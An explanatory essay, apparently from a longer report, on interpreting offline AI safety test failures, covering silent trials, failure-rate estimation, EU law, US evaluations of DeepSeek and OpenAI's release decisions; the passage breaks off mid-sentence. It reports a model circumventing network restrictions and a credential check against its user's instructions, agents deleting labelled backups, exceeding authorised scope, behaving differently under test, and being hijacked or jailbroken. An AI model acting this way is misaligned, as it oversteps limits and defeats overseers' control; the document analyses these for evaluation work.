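There is little agreement on how to run these trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that the scoping review found large differences in how researchers conducted them and what they measured. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, another review, adds that terms and reporting vary and that no formal guidance exists. Two hospitals may therefore both say that a model failed its silent trial even though they measured different things.

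### What nobody does with a silent output

Even a well-run silent trial does not test how people would use the system. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a system that ran on hospital X-rays while its findings stayed hidden from radiologists and other clinicians. Hiding the findings protected patients from automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without enough scrutiny, but it also meant the trial could not show how strong that bias would be.

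A silent trial doesn't show how clinicians would react to the system's output, so a bad result can look better or worse than it is. Suppose a system wrongly flags one healthy X-ray in five. The harm from that same error rate in live use would depend on how radiologists respond. If they can dismiss a false flag at a glance, they lose only a little time. If they order a further scan for each one, patients receive unnecessary radiation and others wait longer. If they see so many false flags that they start to ignore the system, they may overlook the correct ones as well.

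*AI as an intervention* argues that the ideal evaluation measures what happens to patients, preferably in a randomised trial, where chance decides which of them receive care guided by the system. Silent trials are a cheaper step before that. One advantage they have over observing live use is that staff cannot act on the warnings. In live use, a correct warning may lead to treatment that prevents the predicted illness, and the warning will then look like a false alarm.

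Silent trials suit systems that give one answer per case, so the backups agent would be harder to test this way. Staff could see which folder it proposed to delete first, and if that was often a labelled backup, they would have a good reason not to let it work alone. But nobody carries out the deletion, so the disk stays full and the agent never reaches the situation its action would have produced. After the first proposal, the trial therefore has the same weakness as an open-loop driving test.

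### Failures that appeared only in limited use

The remaining step before full release is to let a few people use the system for real work under close watch. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes such a trial of a model built to work on its own for very long periods. The model had been through OpenAI's tests for internal release, but in use it did things those tests had not revealed.

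In one case, the user had told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat. The model instead followed the instructions of the public project it was working on, which asked for results to be posted on a public site. To do so, it spent about an hour getting around restrictions meant to keep it off the outside network. Earlier models had given up at the same barrier, so a test that ended after a few minutes, or that evaluators had designed with those models in mind, could easily have missed this behavior. In another case, the model worked around an automatic check that had blocked it from using a credential. OpenAI observes that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable on its own.

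The company suspended access and turned the incidents into new offline tests. It trained the model to retain its instructions over long tasks and added a monitor that follows each task throughout and can pause it. It reports that improvements on the new tests led to safer behaviour in later use. Failures on these tests are easier to interpret than failures in invented scenarios because the tests come from incidents in the company's own work.

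OpenAI then replayed a small number of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks. These are the company's own judgements, and it gives no rates. The model also did not always repeat its earlier misbehaviour in the replays, partly because its behaviour varies from run to run and partly because OpenAI could not fully reconstruct the original environment. A replay without incident might therefore mean only that the model had not tried the same thing again.

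## From failures in a test to a failure rate in use

A failed test gives a failure rate under test conditions. To estimate how many failures will harm users, evaluators need three more figures, which they can combine in a simple formula:

harmful events = sessions × share of sessions with the trigger situation × failure rate in those sessions × share of failures that safeguards miss

As an invented example, suppose people run a coding agent in 10 million sessions a day, and in one session in 10,000 it meets a warning not to delete something. It would then meet such a warning in 1,000 sessions a day. If it ignored 20% of the warnings, as it did in its test, and had no safeguards, it would make 200 forbidden deletions a day. If it ignored only 5% in use, it would make 50. If safeguards also stopped nine in ten of those, five would remain.

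The offline test supplied only the 20%, and even that may be wrong for live operation. The other figures have to come from elsewhere, and each may be very uncertain. The next table gives an invented range for each factor:

| Factor | Low | High | Possible source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions a day | 10 million | 10 million | Usage records |
| Share with the trigger situation | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Logs of real use |
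| Failure rate in those sessions | 2% | 20% | Offline test, adjusted to match use |
| Share that safeguards miss | 5% | 30% | Tests with safeguards on |
| Harmful events a day | 0.1 | 600 | The product of the four |

The result ranges from one event every ten days to 600 a day. Most of that spread comes from the share of sessions with the trigger situation, which varies by a factor of 100. More test runs would not narrow the estimate of that share. The agent deleted the backups in 12 of 40 runs, so its failure rate in that scenario is between 17% and 47%, with 95% confidence. A thousand more runs would narrow this to a few points, but the developer would learn more by counting how many customers have labelled backups on their disks, which does not require running the new model.

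Each factor has to be measured on the cases that remain after the previous factors are applied. A permission limit that stops 90% of all bad commands may stop a much smaller share of this agent's deletions if the agent tends to fail when it has full access. The formula also counts events without weighing how much damage each one does.

### The factors measured in a real product

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) measured several of these factors for Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Four of the six researchers work for the company that makes Ash.

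On one benchmark, Ash gave harmful replies to 0.4% of prompts about suicide and self-harm, and to 10.0% when the prompts added "This is for a presentation". Neither figure measures how many users are at risk. To estimate that, clinicians read 600 randomly chosen real conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six (1%). Ash had pointed the user to crisis resources in all six.

The researchers also used an AI judge to search 20,000 real conversations. Clinicians then checked those that the judge flagged but Ash's separate safety classifier had missed, and confirmed suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 80 of them. The chatbot had offered crisis resources in 77 of the 80, so the classifier and the chatbot had both failed in three known cases, or about one in 6,700 of the conversations searched. One of those three users had received crisis resources a week before the missed conversation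 and received them again three days after it.

The benchmark counted harmful content and the audit counted missing crisis resources, so dividing one rate by the other would not give a valid correction factor. The audit would not have counted a reply that included a hotline number but also contained harmful content.

### Reweighting test cases to match use

Evaluators often fill a test with hard cases because those reveal the most failures. If they know how common each kind of case is in use, they can correct for this by importance weighting. They give each test case a weight:

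weight = share of such cases in use ÷ share of such cases in the test

The estimated failure rate in use is then the sum of the weights of the failed cases, divided by the number of cases.

Suppose the 20% in the first example came from 500 test cases of two kinds, again with invented numbers:

| | Clear warnings | Obscure warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases | 200 (40%) | 300 (60%) |
| Share in use | 90% | 10% |
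| Weight | 2.25 | 0.167 |
| Failures in the test | 4 | 96 |
| Weighted failures | 9 | 16 |

The raw failure rate is 100 out of 500, or 20%. After weighting, it is 25 out of 500, or 5%. The rate drops because most of the failures came from a kind of warning that customers seldom write, not because the agent became safer.

The method works only if every kind of case that occurs in use also appears in the test. Suppose 2% of the warnings in use are in a language that the test left out, and the agent ignores every warning in that language. Weighting can't account for these warnings because the test contains none like them. The true rate would be 6.9%, and no one could tell from the test data that the 5% estimate was too low.

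Weighting can also make an estimate depend on very few failures. In this example, four failures on clear warnings account for more than a third of the estimated rate, and one more would raise it from 5% to 5.45%. Weighting corrects only the mix of cases, so the weighted rate will still be wrong if the agent treats the same warning differently because it suspects a test, as Hsu and Arnesen's agents did.

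The same mathematics can estimate how often a model gives a rare harmful answer to a single prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common. They then sampled answers from this unsafe version and weighted each by how likely the original model was to produce it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than running the original model. As before, the unsafe version must be able to produce every answer that the original can.

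Their results show why "it failed at least once" is a poor summary of a test. They put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The model complied with 1.6% of the requests when they took only its most likely answer, and complied at least once with 74.0% when they sampled 10,000 answers to each. A request that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts on average has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000, so many of the requests in the 74.0% may almost never work for a user who asks once. But if users sent a million such requests a day, the model would give about 100 harmful answers.

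Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request in innocuous ways could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. This is a problem for weighting by kind, as in the table above, because two warnings that seem equally clear to a person may have very different effects on the agent.

### A bad result as a diagnosis

Evaluators who can't estimate all four factors can still ask how likely a system is to be unsafe, given that it failed a test. Doctors face the same problem with a positive result for a disease. The answer depends on the prior, which is how likely the system was to be unsafe before the test. It also depends on the detection rate, the share of unsafe systems that fail the test, and on the false-alarm rate, the share of acceptably safe systems that fail it. Bayes' rule combines them:

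probability that a system that failed is unsafe = (prior × detection rate) ÷ (prior × detection rate + (1 − prior) × false-alarm rate)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 systems are unsafe in use, so the prior is 10%. The test detects 90% of the unsafe ones, so 90 of them fail. If the false-alarm rate is 30%, 270 of the 900 safe systems fail too. Of the 360 systems that fail, 90 (25%) are unsafe. If the false-alarm rate is 3%, 27 safe systems fail, and 77% of the systems that fail are unsafe.

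Better detection can't make up for frequent false alarms. Even if the test caught all 100 unsafe systems, with a false-alarm rate of 30% only 27% of the systems that fail would be unsafe. The detection rate matters much more for interpreting a pass. With false alarms still at 30%, 1.6% of the systems that pass are unsafe if the test detects 90% of unsafe systems, and 7.4% if it detects 50%.

When a condition is rare, a large share of even an accurate test's alarms can be false. Stamatis and colleagues compared their AI judge with the clinicians on the 600 random conversations. The judge flagged all six that contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five of the other 594. Its false-alarm rate was below 1%, yet five of its 11 flags were wrong. If 10% of the conversations had contained such content, about 93% of the flags from a judge with the same rates would have been correct.

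To measure either rate for a test of whole AI systems, evaluators would need a set of systems whose safety in use they already knew, and they seldom have one. Even the judge's perfect detection rate came from only six cases, so the true rate could be as low as 54%.

Evaluators can sometimes find a false alarm by checking what the test recorded. A post on the forum LessWrong, *scheming evals mislead in both directions*, describes a detector for covert misconduct that appeared to show OpenAI's o1 model scheming, but the detector had scored an empty file as a violation. The same type of detector recorded Claude Opus responding to a harmful plan in 12% of runs, although the model had responded in all of them. The detector counted only secret actions, and the model had responded openly by flagging the plan in its report.

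A second test also helps if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. With the 30% false-alarm rate, a system that fails one test has a 25% chance of being unsafe. If it also fails a second, independent test with the same error rates, the chance rises to 50%. Repeating one scenario 40 times doesn't have this effect. If the detector misreads an empty file in the scenario once, it will probably misread it every time.

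### What a clean result leaves open

If a system fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest failure rate compatible with seeing no failures, at 95% confidence. For large *n*, this rate is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

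An agent that heeds all 3,000 warnings in a test may therefore still ignore one in 1,000. In the example with 1,000 warnings a day, that would be about one failure a day before safeguards are applied.

A random sample with no failures can still leave a weak bound on the failure rate. Stamatis and colleagues found no failures of the whole system in their 600 conversations, so the rate could have been as high as 0.5%, or 100 in 20,000. Their targeted search of 20,000 conversations found three failures, which they adjust to at most about 5.5 to allow for cases the judge may have missed. This lower figure depends on the judge's detection rate, whereas the 0.5% bound requires only random sampling and the clinicians' reading.

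The rule of three also applies to false alarms. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tested an evaluation protocol on 20 components with no real effect, and it raised no false signals. The paper reports this as an upper limit of 13.9% on the false-positive rate, not as evidence that the evaluator has no false positives. (For so few trials, the exact formula gives a slightly lower limit than the 15% from the rule of three.) If a safety test had the same record on 20 safe systems, its false-alarm rate could also be 13.9%. At that rate, with a 10% prior and 90% detection, a bad result would mean only a 42% chance that the system was unsafe.

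### A condition rare in tests but common in use

The rule of three assumes that the trials resemble use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves how wrong an estimate can be when they don't. In black-box testing, evaluators see a model's inputs and outputs but not its internals. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car tested on roads with little snow and then sold to someone in a snowy region.

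The theorem uses four quantities:

- ε is the chance that a test case contains the trigger, such as snow.
- δ is the chance that a case in use contains it, which is greater than ε.
- *L* is the increase in expected loss when the trigger is present, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- *m* is the number of test cases, drawn at random.

Consider two cars that drive identically except in snow, where one of them is dangerous. Their risks in use differ by at least δ*L*. If no test case contains snow, which happens with probability (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>, the results are the same for both cars, and the evaluator can only guess which one it is. A wrong guess puts the risk estimate off by at least half the difference, and a guess is wrong half the time. So for at least one of the cars, whatever method the evaluator uses:

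expected error in the estimated risk ≥ (δ*L*/4) × (1 − ε)<sup>*m*</sup>

Suppose snow appears in one test drive in 1,000 (ε = 0.001) but on half of the owner's trips (δ = 0.5), and that it raises the expected loss by 0.8. The two cars' risks then differ by 0.4. After 100 test drives, there is a 90% chance that the evaluator has seen no snow, and the expected error is at least 0.09. The evaluator needs 2,996 drives for a 95% chance of seeing snow, close to the 3,000 given by the rule of three. The lower bound on the expected error then falls to 0.005.

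An evaluator who thinks of snow can test the car in snow. Srivastava proves a separate bound for evaluators who choose their own cases, but it covers only triggers scattered at random, where no choice of cases is better than another. Such a trigger is on average as rare in use as in the test, and with the same ε, *L* and *m* the minimum error is only 0.00018. To make a trigger common in use but keep a clever evaluator from finding it, Srivastava has to hide it with cryptography. The proofs concern worst-case models, and Srivastava says they do not imply that ordinary trained models behave this way.

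The theorem is a reason for caution about tests that find no failures. If the car crashes in one of the rare snowy tests, the evaluator knows which of the two cars it is, but still doesn't know δ. The dangerous car adds 0.4 to the risk for the owner in the snowy region, but only 0.0008 for someone who meets snow on one trip in 1,000. In the theorem, the trigger is rarer in testing than in use. Constructed scenarios usually reverse this, since evaluators put the trigger into every run.

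### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A model may pass every test case but come close to failing some. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these near-failures to forecast how the model will behave on many more prompts.

For each test prompt, the researchers estimate the elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, suggests that if *p* is the highest elicitation probability among *n* prompts, −log(−log *p*) should rise in nearly a straight line with log *n*. The researchers fit this line to the ten test prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

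Here is an invented example of such a line, in which −ln *p* halves whenever the number of prompts grows tenfold:

| Number of prompts | −ln *p* for the worst prompt | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 | 37% |

A developer who ran each of 1,000 test prompts once might well see no failures. Yet the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 similar prompts will cause a failure more than a third of the time.

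Jones and colleagues tested the method on AI-written prompts that asked how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, the predicted probability for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86% of cases. Across all their combinations of test size and deployment size, the prediction was within a factor of ten in 72% of cases and too low in 34%. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave predictions that were too low in 72% of cases.

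The "deployment" in these experiments was a larger set of prompts from the same generator, with no real users. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study what happens when prompts in use differ from those in the test. A factor of ten is also a wide margin for a decision about release, since for the invented agent it is the difference between five deletions a day and 50.

Schwarzer and Niekum (*Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, 2026) checked the method on real prompts labelled toxic in the WildChat collection. They measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all 11 models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to make a forecast for 2,050 others, and it was too low by a factor of about 60.

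They trace the errors to several causes. Chance differences in which prompts enter the test tend to make the forecast slightly too high when it uses ten prompts. If the highest scores follow a curve instead of a straight line, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. If the test lacks a rare kind of prompt that occurs in use, the forecast will tend to be too low, and importance weighting fails for the same reason. No forecasting method can correct for the missing prompts when the model's scores on common prompts carry little information about the rare ones.

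Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures become easier to predict. This training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in an experiment where a model had to keep a password secret, and by a factor of 14 in a simple simulated maze. These results are promising for small artificial tasks, but a developer can't use the method to fix a bad forecast about a product already in use without changing the product.

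A high forecast therefore gives more reason to look for the predicted failures than to conclude that users will encounter them. Searching for bad prompts has a similar weakness. Jones and colleagues note that a search can find failures too rare to arise in practice, and can miss common ones if it covers the wrong prompts.

### Stating the assumptions

Every method in this section turns a test result into an estimate by adding assumptions. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that developers should publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. It lists three assumptions for tests of existing models: that evaluators have considered every relevant way of causing harm, that the test tasks are good proxies for the dangerous tasks, and that evaluators have drawn out the model's full abilities.

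Developers need these assumptions mainly when they argue that a system is safe because a test found no failures. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), by the same two researchers, illustrates how the last assumption can fail. GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of the software flaws of one type in a benchmark. With a better scaffold, it exploited 71% on its first attempt and 100% when it had several attempts.

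A bad test result supports a claim about what a model can do with fewer assumptions than a claim about how often it will fail in use. A model that breaks into a test network can break into at least that network, and Barnett and Thiergart call this a lower bound on its capabilities. They add that it is unclear how far an ability shown in one context carries over to another. A failure rate measured in a test isn't a lower bound on the rate in use, because the coding agent may ignore warnings less often on customers' machines than in the sandbox.

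An evaluator who says that the agent will destroy customers' backups should therefore also state their assumptions and give a source or a plausible range for each factor in the formula. If the evaluator has no idea how often customers label their backups, they should report only the 30% failure rate in one scenario and not estimate how many backups customers will lose.

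## How regulators and developers have acted on offline AI tests

Regulators and companies seldom know every factor in that formula when they get a bad test result, but they still have to decide what to do. How much evidence they need depends on the decision, and opening an investigation takes much less than ordering a product off the market.

### Standards of proof in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems and the general-purpose models on which many of them run. Its strictest rules for systems apply to "high-risk" ones, such as software that ranks job applicants. Six articles bear on what a bad test result can lead to:

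| Article | Who acts | What sets off the duty or power | Must harm have happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider of a high-risk system | Known and reasonably foreseeable risks | No |
| 60 | Provider testing a high-risk system in real conditions | A serious incident during the test | Usually |
| 79 | National authority | Sufficient reason to consider that a system presents a risk, then a finding that it breaks the Act | No |
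| 82 | National authority | A risk from a high-risk system that complies with the Act | No |
| 92 | European Commission | Too little information to judge compliance, or a systemic risk to investigate | No |
| 93 | European Commission | A breach, or a serious and substantiated concern | No |

Article 9 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to test it before sale against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. This prevents anyone from changing the thresholds after seeing the results, though a provider can still choose lenient ones. The provider must consider foreseeable misuse as well as the intended purpose, and reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. These duties apply from December 2027 at the earliest.

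Article 60 of the EU AI Act lets providers of some high-risk systems test them on real people before sale. They need an approved plan and, in most cases, the participants' informed consent, and people must be able to reverse or disregard the system's outputs. After a serious incident, the provider must limit the danger immediately or suspend the test. The Act defines a serious incident mainly by its consequences, such as a death or serious damage to property, so a near miss would not normally count.

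Article 79 of the EU AI Act requires a national authority to evaluate an AI system when it has "sufficient reason to consider" that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights (*Article 79*, copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity (*Article 79*, annotated copy published by Springlex, 2024).

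The article also uses a definition from an older EU regulation on product checks. A product presents a risk if it has the potential to cause more harm than is reasonable and acceptable in normal or reasonably foreseeable use. An offline test can show that an AI system has this potential, but the rest of the definition requires evidence about use, including how often the trigger situation arises and whether safeguards work.

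A risk alone does not entitle the authority to order changes under Article 79. According to the European Commission's *Article 79*, the authority requires corrective action, which can include withdrawal or recall, if it finds that the system breaks the Act. If the company does too little, the authority can restrict or prohibit the system. Under Article 82, however, an authority that finds a risk in a high-risk system must require measures to remove the risk even if the system complies with the Act, according to Springlex's *Article 82 Compliant AI systems which present a risk* (2024).

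These two articles might not let regulators act against the coding agent that deleted the backups. Its 12 deletions might be enough reason to open an evaluation, since full disks and labelled backups are common. But a tool for clearing disks would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 82 would not apply. The Act places few duties on systems that are not high-risk, so there are few the agent could have breached.

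The European Commission oversees general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model if the provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Commission can run the evaluation through an interface or with access to the source code. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an investigation by reporting a suspected risk.

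Article 93 lets the Commission require measures to reduce the danger if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk. A well-designed offline test could meet that standard even if no incident had occurred in use. The Commission can also restrict or recall a model under the same article, which requires only that the step be necessary and appropriate. A provider would no doubt argue that a recall needs at least as much evidence as a lesser measure.

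No authority appears to have published a measure under Articles 79, 82 or 93 by December 2026. Article 79 has applied only since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, and the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models date from the same day. Many future cases may start with evidence from live operation, because the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* describes complaints from individuals as essential to enforcement.

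### Compensation under the new liability directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies only once somebody has suffered damage. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. It is too recent for courts to have interpreted it.

A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, the needs of the product's intended users and any recall or other safety intervention. The injured person must normally prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

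The directive eases that burden with presumptions, which the defendant can rebut. A court must presume a defect if:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of damage; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

The second presumption could make offline tests very important. If a test proves that a product breaks a safety requirement, the claimant doesn't also have to prove how often it fails in use. A further presumption applies if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant then has to show only that a defect, a causal link or both are likely.

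Suppose the agent deletes a customer's family photos from a folder marked "do not delete", and nobody can reconstruct why. The sandbox test, in which the agent did the same thing in 30% of runs, would help show that a defect is likely. The developer could reply that the sandbox differed from the customer's computer. American judges would consider such differences under the substantial-similarity rule before a jury saw the test, but the directive has no equivalent rule and lets national courts weigh the evidence. A hospital that lost patient records couldn't use the directive, which compensates only individuals and excludes data used for professional purposes.

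An earlier judgment suggests that a claimant may not need to prove that their own copy of a product was faulty. In *Boston Scientific* (2015), the EU Court of Justice considered pacemakers and implanted defibrillators from product groups with a potential defect. It held that a court could treat every device in such a group as defective without proof that a particular one was faulty. The court stressed that patients depended on these devices and that failure could do exceptional damage. The argument would therefore be weaker for a disk-cleanup program.

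### American findings on DeepSeek

In the United States, the government has mostly published its findings from offline AI tests as evaluations, without issuing any orders. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency. In September 2025, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports two main security results.

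In agent hijacking, malicious instructions divert an agent from the user's task. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, followed such instructions 12 times as often on average as agents based on the American frontier models tested. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. With one common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

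Ratios like the first are useful for choosing between models but don't give the risk of using either. A model that is 12 times as easy to hijack might fail in 6% of attacks where its rival fails in 0.5%, or in 60% where its rival fails in 5%. A company's agent that meets ten attacks a month would be hijacked six times a month at the 60% rate, and about once every seven weeks at the 6% rate.

The jailbreak result is already a rate, but it applies only when somebody tries that technique. That may almost never happen at a company whose trusted staff use the model on internal documents, so the result matters much more for a public chatbot.

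CAISI's test also has an advantage over most tests of commercial models, because the model it tested may be very close to the system some people use. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models and run them without further safeguards. An American model used through its developer's service may have protections that a downloaded model lacks, so the gap between them may not come entirely from how the developers trained their models. The comparison is still fair for a customer choosing between those two options.

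NIST concluded cautiously that the shortcomings "may pose a risk" to application developers, consumers and national security. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* reports that the researchers called their findings preliminary and limited to the domains they had tested. But in the same announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Tests of three models from one developer can't establish a claim about the use of all foreign models.

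Critics also questioned the purpose of the evaluation. Eric Hartford, who develops open models, objected in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* that the evaluation had found no backdoors or covert transfer of users' data. He was right to separate these from weak resistance to attack, because a model can be easy to hijack even if nobody designed it to spy. NIST says the evaluation responded to a presidential plan that directed CAISI to study Chinese models and compare them with American ones. That is a reason to check how CAISI chose its tests, but the failures it measured are still real.

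CAISI dealt with that concern more directly in its evaluation of a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) states that CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not have picked them for their results. V4 Pro looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks that DeepSeek had reported, but closer to one released eight months earlier on CAISI's. It scored 74% on a public set of programming problems, close to the 81% of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only 44% on a private programming test where GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

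Those results concern capability and cost. The V4 Pro evaluation reports no hijacking or jailbreak tests, and the 2025 results may not still hold for a model with different training. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, which describes a November 2025 evaluation, likewise found that the most capable Chinese model of the time lagged behind the leading American ones. Being less capable is not a safety defect, although a customer might reasonably prefer the more capable model.

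### What a benchmark result supports

In January 2026, NIST also published draft guidance on what evaluators may conclude from such tests, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2). The guidance is voluntary and covers tests that a program can run and score. NIST acknowledges in its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, that these tests "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives".

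Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports that the draft asks evaluators not to generalise beyond a benchmark's intended scope, to report the uncertainty of their scores, and to document whether the benchmark measures what they care about directly or only as a proxy. By that standard, the coding agent's evaluator could report the 12 deletions but not call the product unsafe.

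In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers support the advice on qualified claims but think the draft pays too little attention to reliability. Drawing on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models, they argue that two agents with the same score can be very different to use. Users can avoid giving an agent the tasks it always fails, but not if it fails different tasks each time.

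An average score also hides severity, because it counts a wrongly formatted answer and a deleted production database as one failure each. The Princeton researchers want evaluators to also report the worst outcomes and say whether a person will check the agent's work. An agent that is right 90% of the time might be a useful assistant but a bad replacement for a person.

The same comment describes a false alarm caused by the test itself. A widely used customer-service benchmark contained grading errors, so agents that confidently solved a task could lose marks and appear overconfident. When the researchers kept only tasks they had verified, the agents' scores for predicting their own failures improved in almost every case.

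NIST's draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations and the international guidance built on it do little to settle what should follow a bad result. In their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) and other civil rights groups ask NIST to recommend courses of action for when an evaluation discovers harm. They also ask for field tests in areas such as housing and lending. The alliance had tested how language models recommend homes to buyers of different races, and its staff read the raw data and found faults that the automated scoring had missed. In July 2026 an international network of government AI testing bodies published its own guidance, NAAIMES (2026), which excludes the interpretation of results from its scope.

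NIST lists whether current AI evaluations "generalize to other domains and real-world settings" as an open question. In separate guidance on monitoring, NIST (2026) calls measurement after deployment necessary to confirm that a system works as expected in real conditions. NIST's August 2026 draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, sets out a way to design assessments around a system's real-world impact.

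### A talking bear withdrawn from sale

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, got a faster result with a much simpler test. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, published in November 2025, its researchers talked to several toys containing AI chatbots. The worst was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from FoloToy that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. It told the researchers where to find knives and matches and how to light a match, and in longer conversations it described sexual practices in detail.

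FoloToy suspended sales within days and announced a safety audit. OpenAI cut off the company's access for breaking its policies. About a week later, FoloToy put the bear back on sale and said it had strengthened the toy's safeguards.

This did not require a child to be hurt, and PIRG did not estimate how many would be. But its evidence was strong on some points where AI tests are weak. The researchers used the product as sold in shops, with its safeguards on, and talked to it as a customer would. A child might easily ask about matches, and if the bear answers, there may be no other safeguard.

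The sexual conversations are harder to judge because the researchers introduced the subject, although the bear then raised further topics by itself. Few young children would start that way, so the test doesn't show how often the bear would have talked this way to a child. FoloToy could still reasonably withdraw a toy that was capable of it. OpenAI needed even less evidence about how the toy was used, because it was enforcing a rule and the transcripts showed a breach.

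### OpenAI's decisions on Astra

OpenAI bases decisions about its models largely on capability thresholds. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, it does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. At the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Under the 2025 version, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

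A threshold like this doesn't require an estimate of how many attacks will happen. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes how an internal advisory group then reviews reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders. The company therefore sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers EU and US rules, notes that the two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently, so the company's legal commitments may use a different standard.

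OpenAI has often acted before it was sure that a model had reached a threshold. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that the company was assuming new models could pose a High risk (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). On 7 August 2026, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, and paused internal work with the model that did not meet its tightened controls. "Cannot rule out" is a very low standard of proof, because an inconclusive test is enough to meet it.

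The Hugging Face break-in showed that some of OpenAI's unreleased models could harm outsiders. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company then tightened its sandboxes, network access and permissions, and paused its largest planned training run of one kind. OpenAI was therefore responding to an actual incident, not only to a benchmark forecast.

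OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. OpenAI accepted that the model was extremely capable at hacking but judged it safe enough to sell with safeguards. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full cybersecurity abilities. The UK government later tested Astra with its safeguards off, and the model took control of a simulated network. This result is consistent with OpenAI's view of the model's hacking ability but provides little evidence about whether the model is safe with safeguards on.

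On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved a public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope. OpenAI did not need to know how often customers would see the same behaviour to postpone the release.

### Why a delay needs less proof than a recall

A simple comparison of costs explains why this was reasonable. Let *p* be the probability that a product is unsafe, *H* the harm avoided by withholding an unsafe product, and *D* the loss from withholding a safe one. Withholding the product does more good than harm on average if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*D*, which is the same as:

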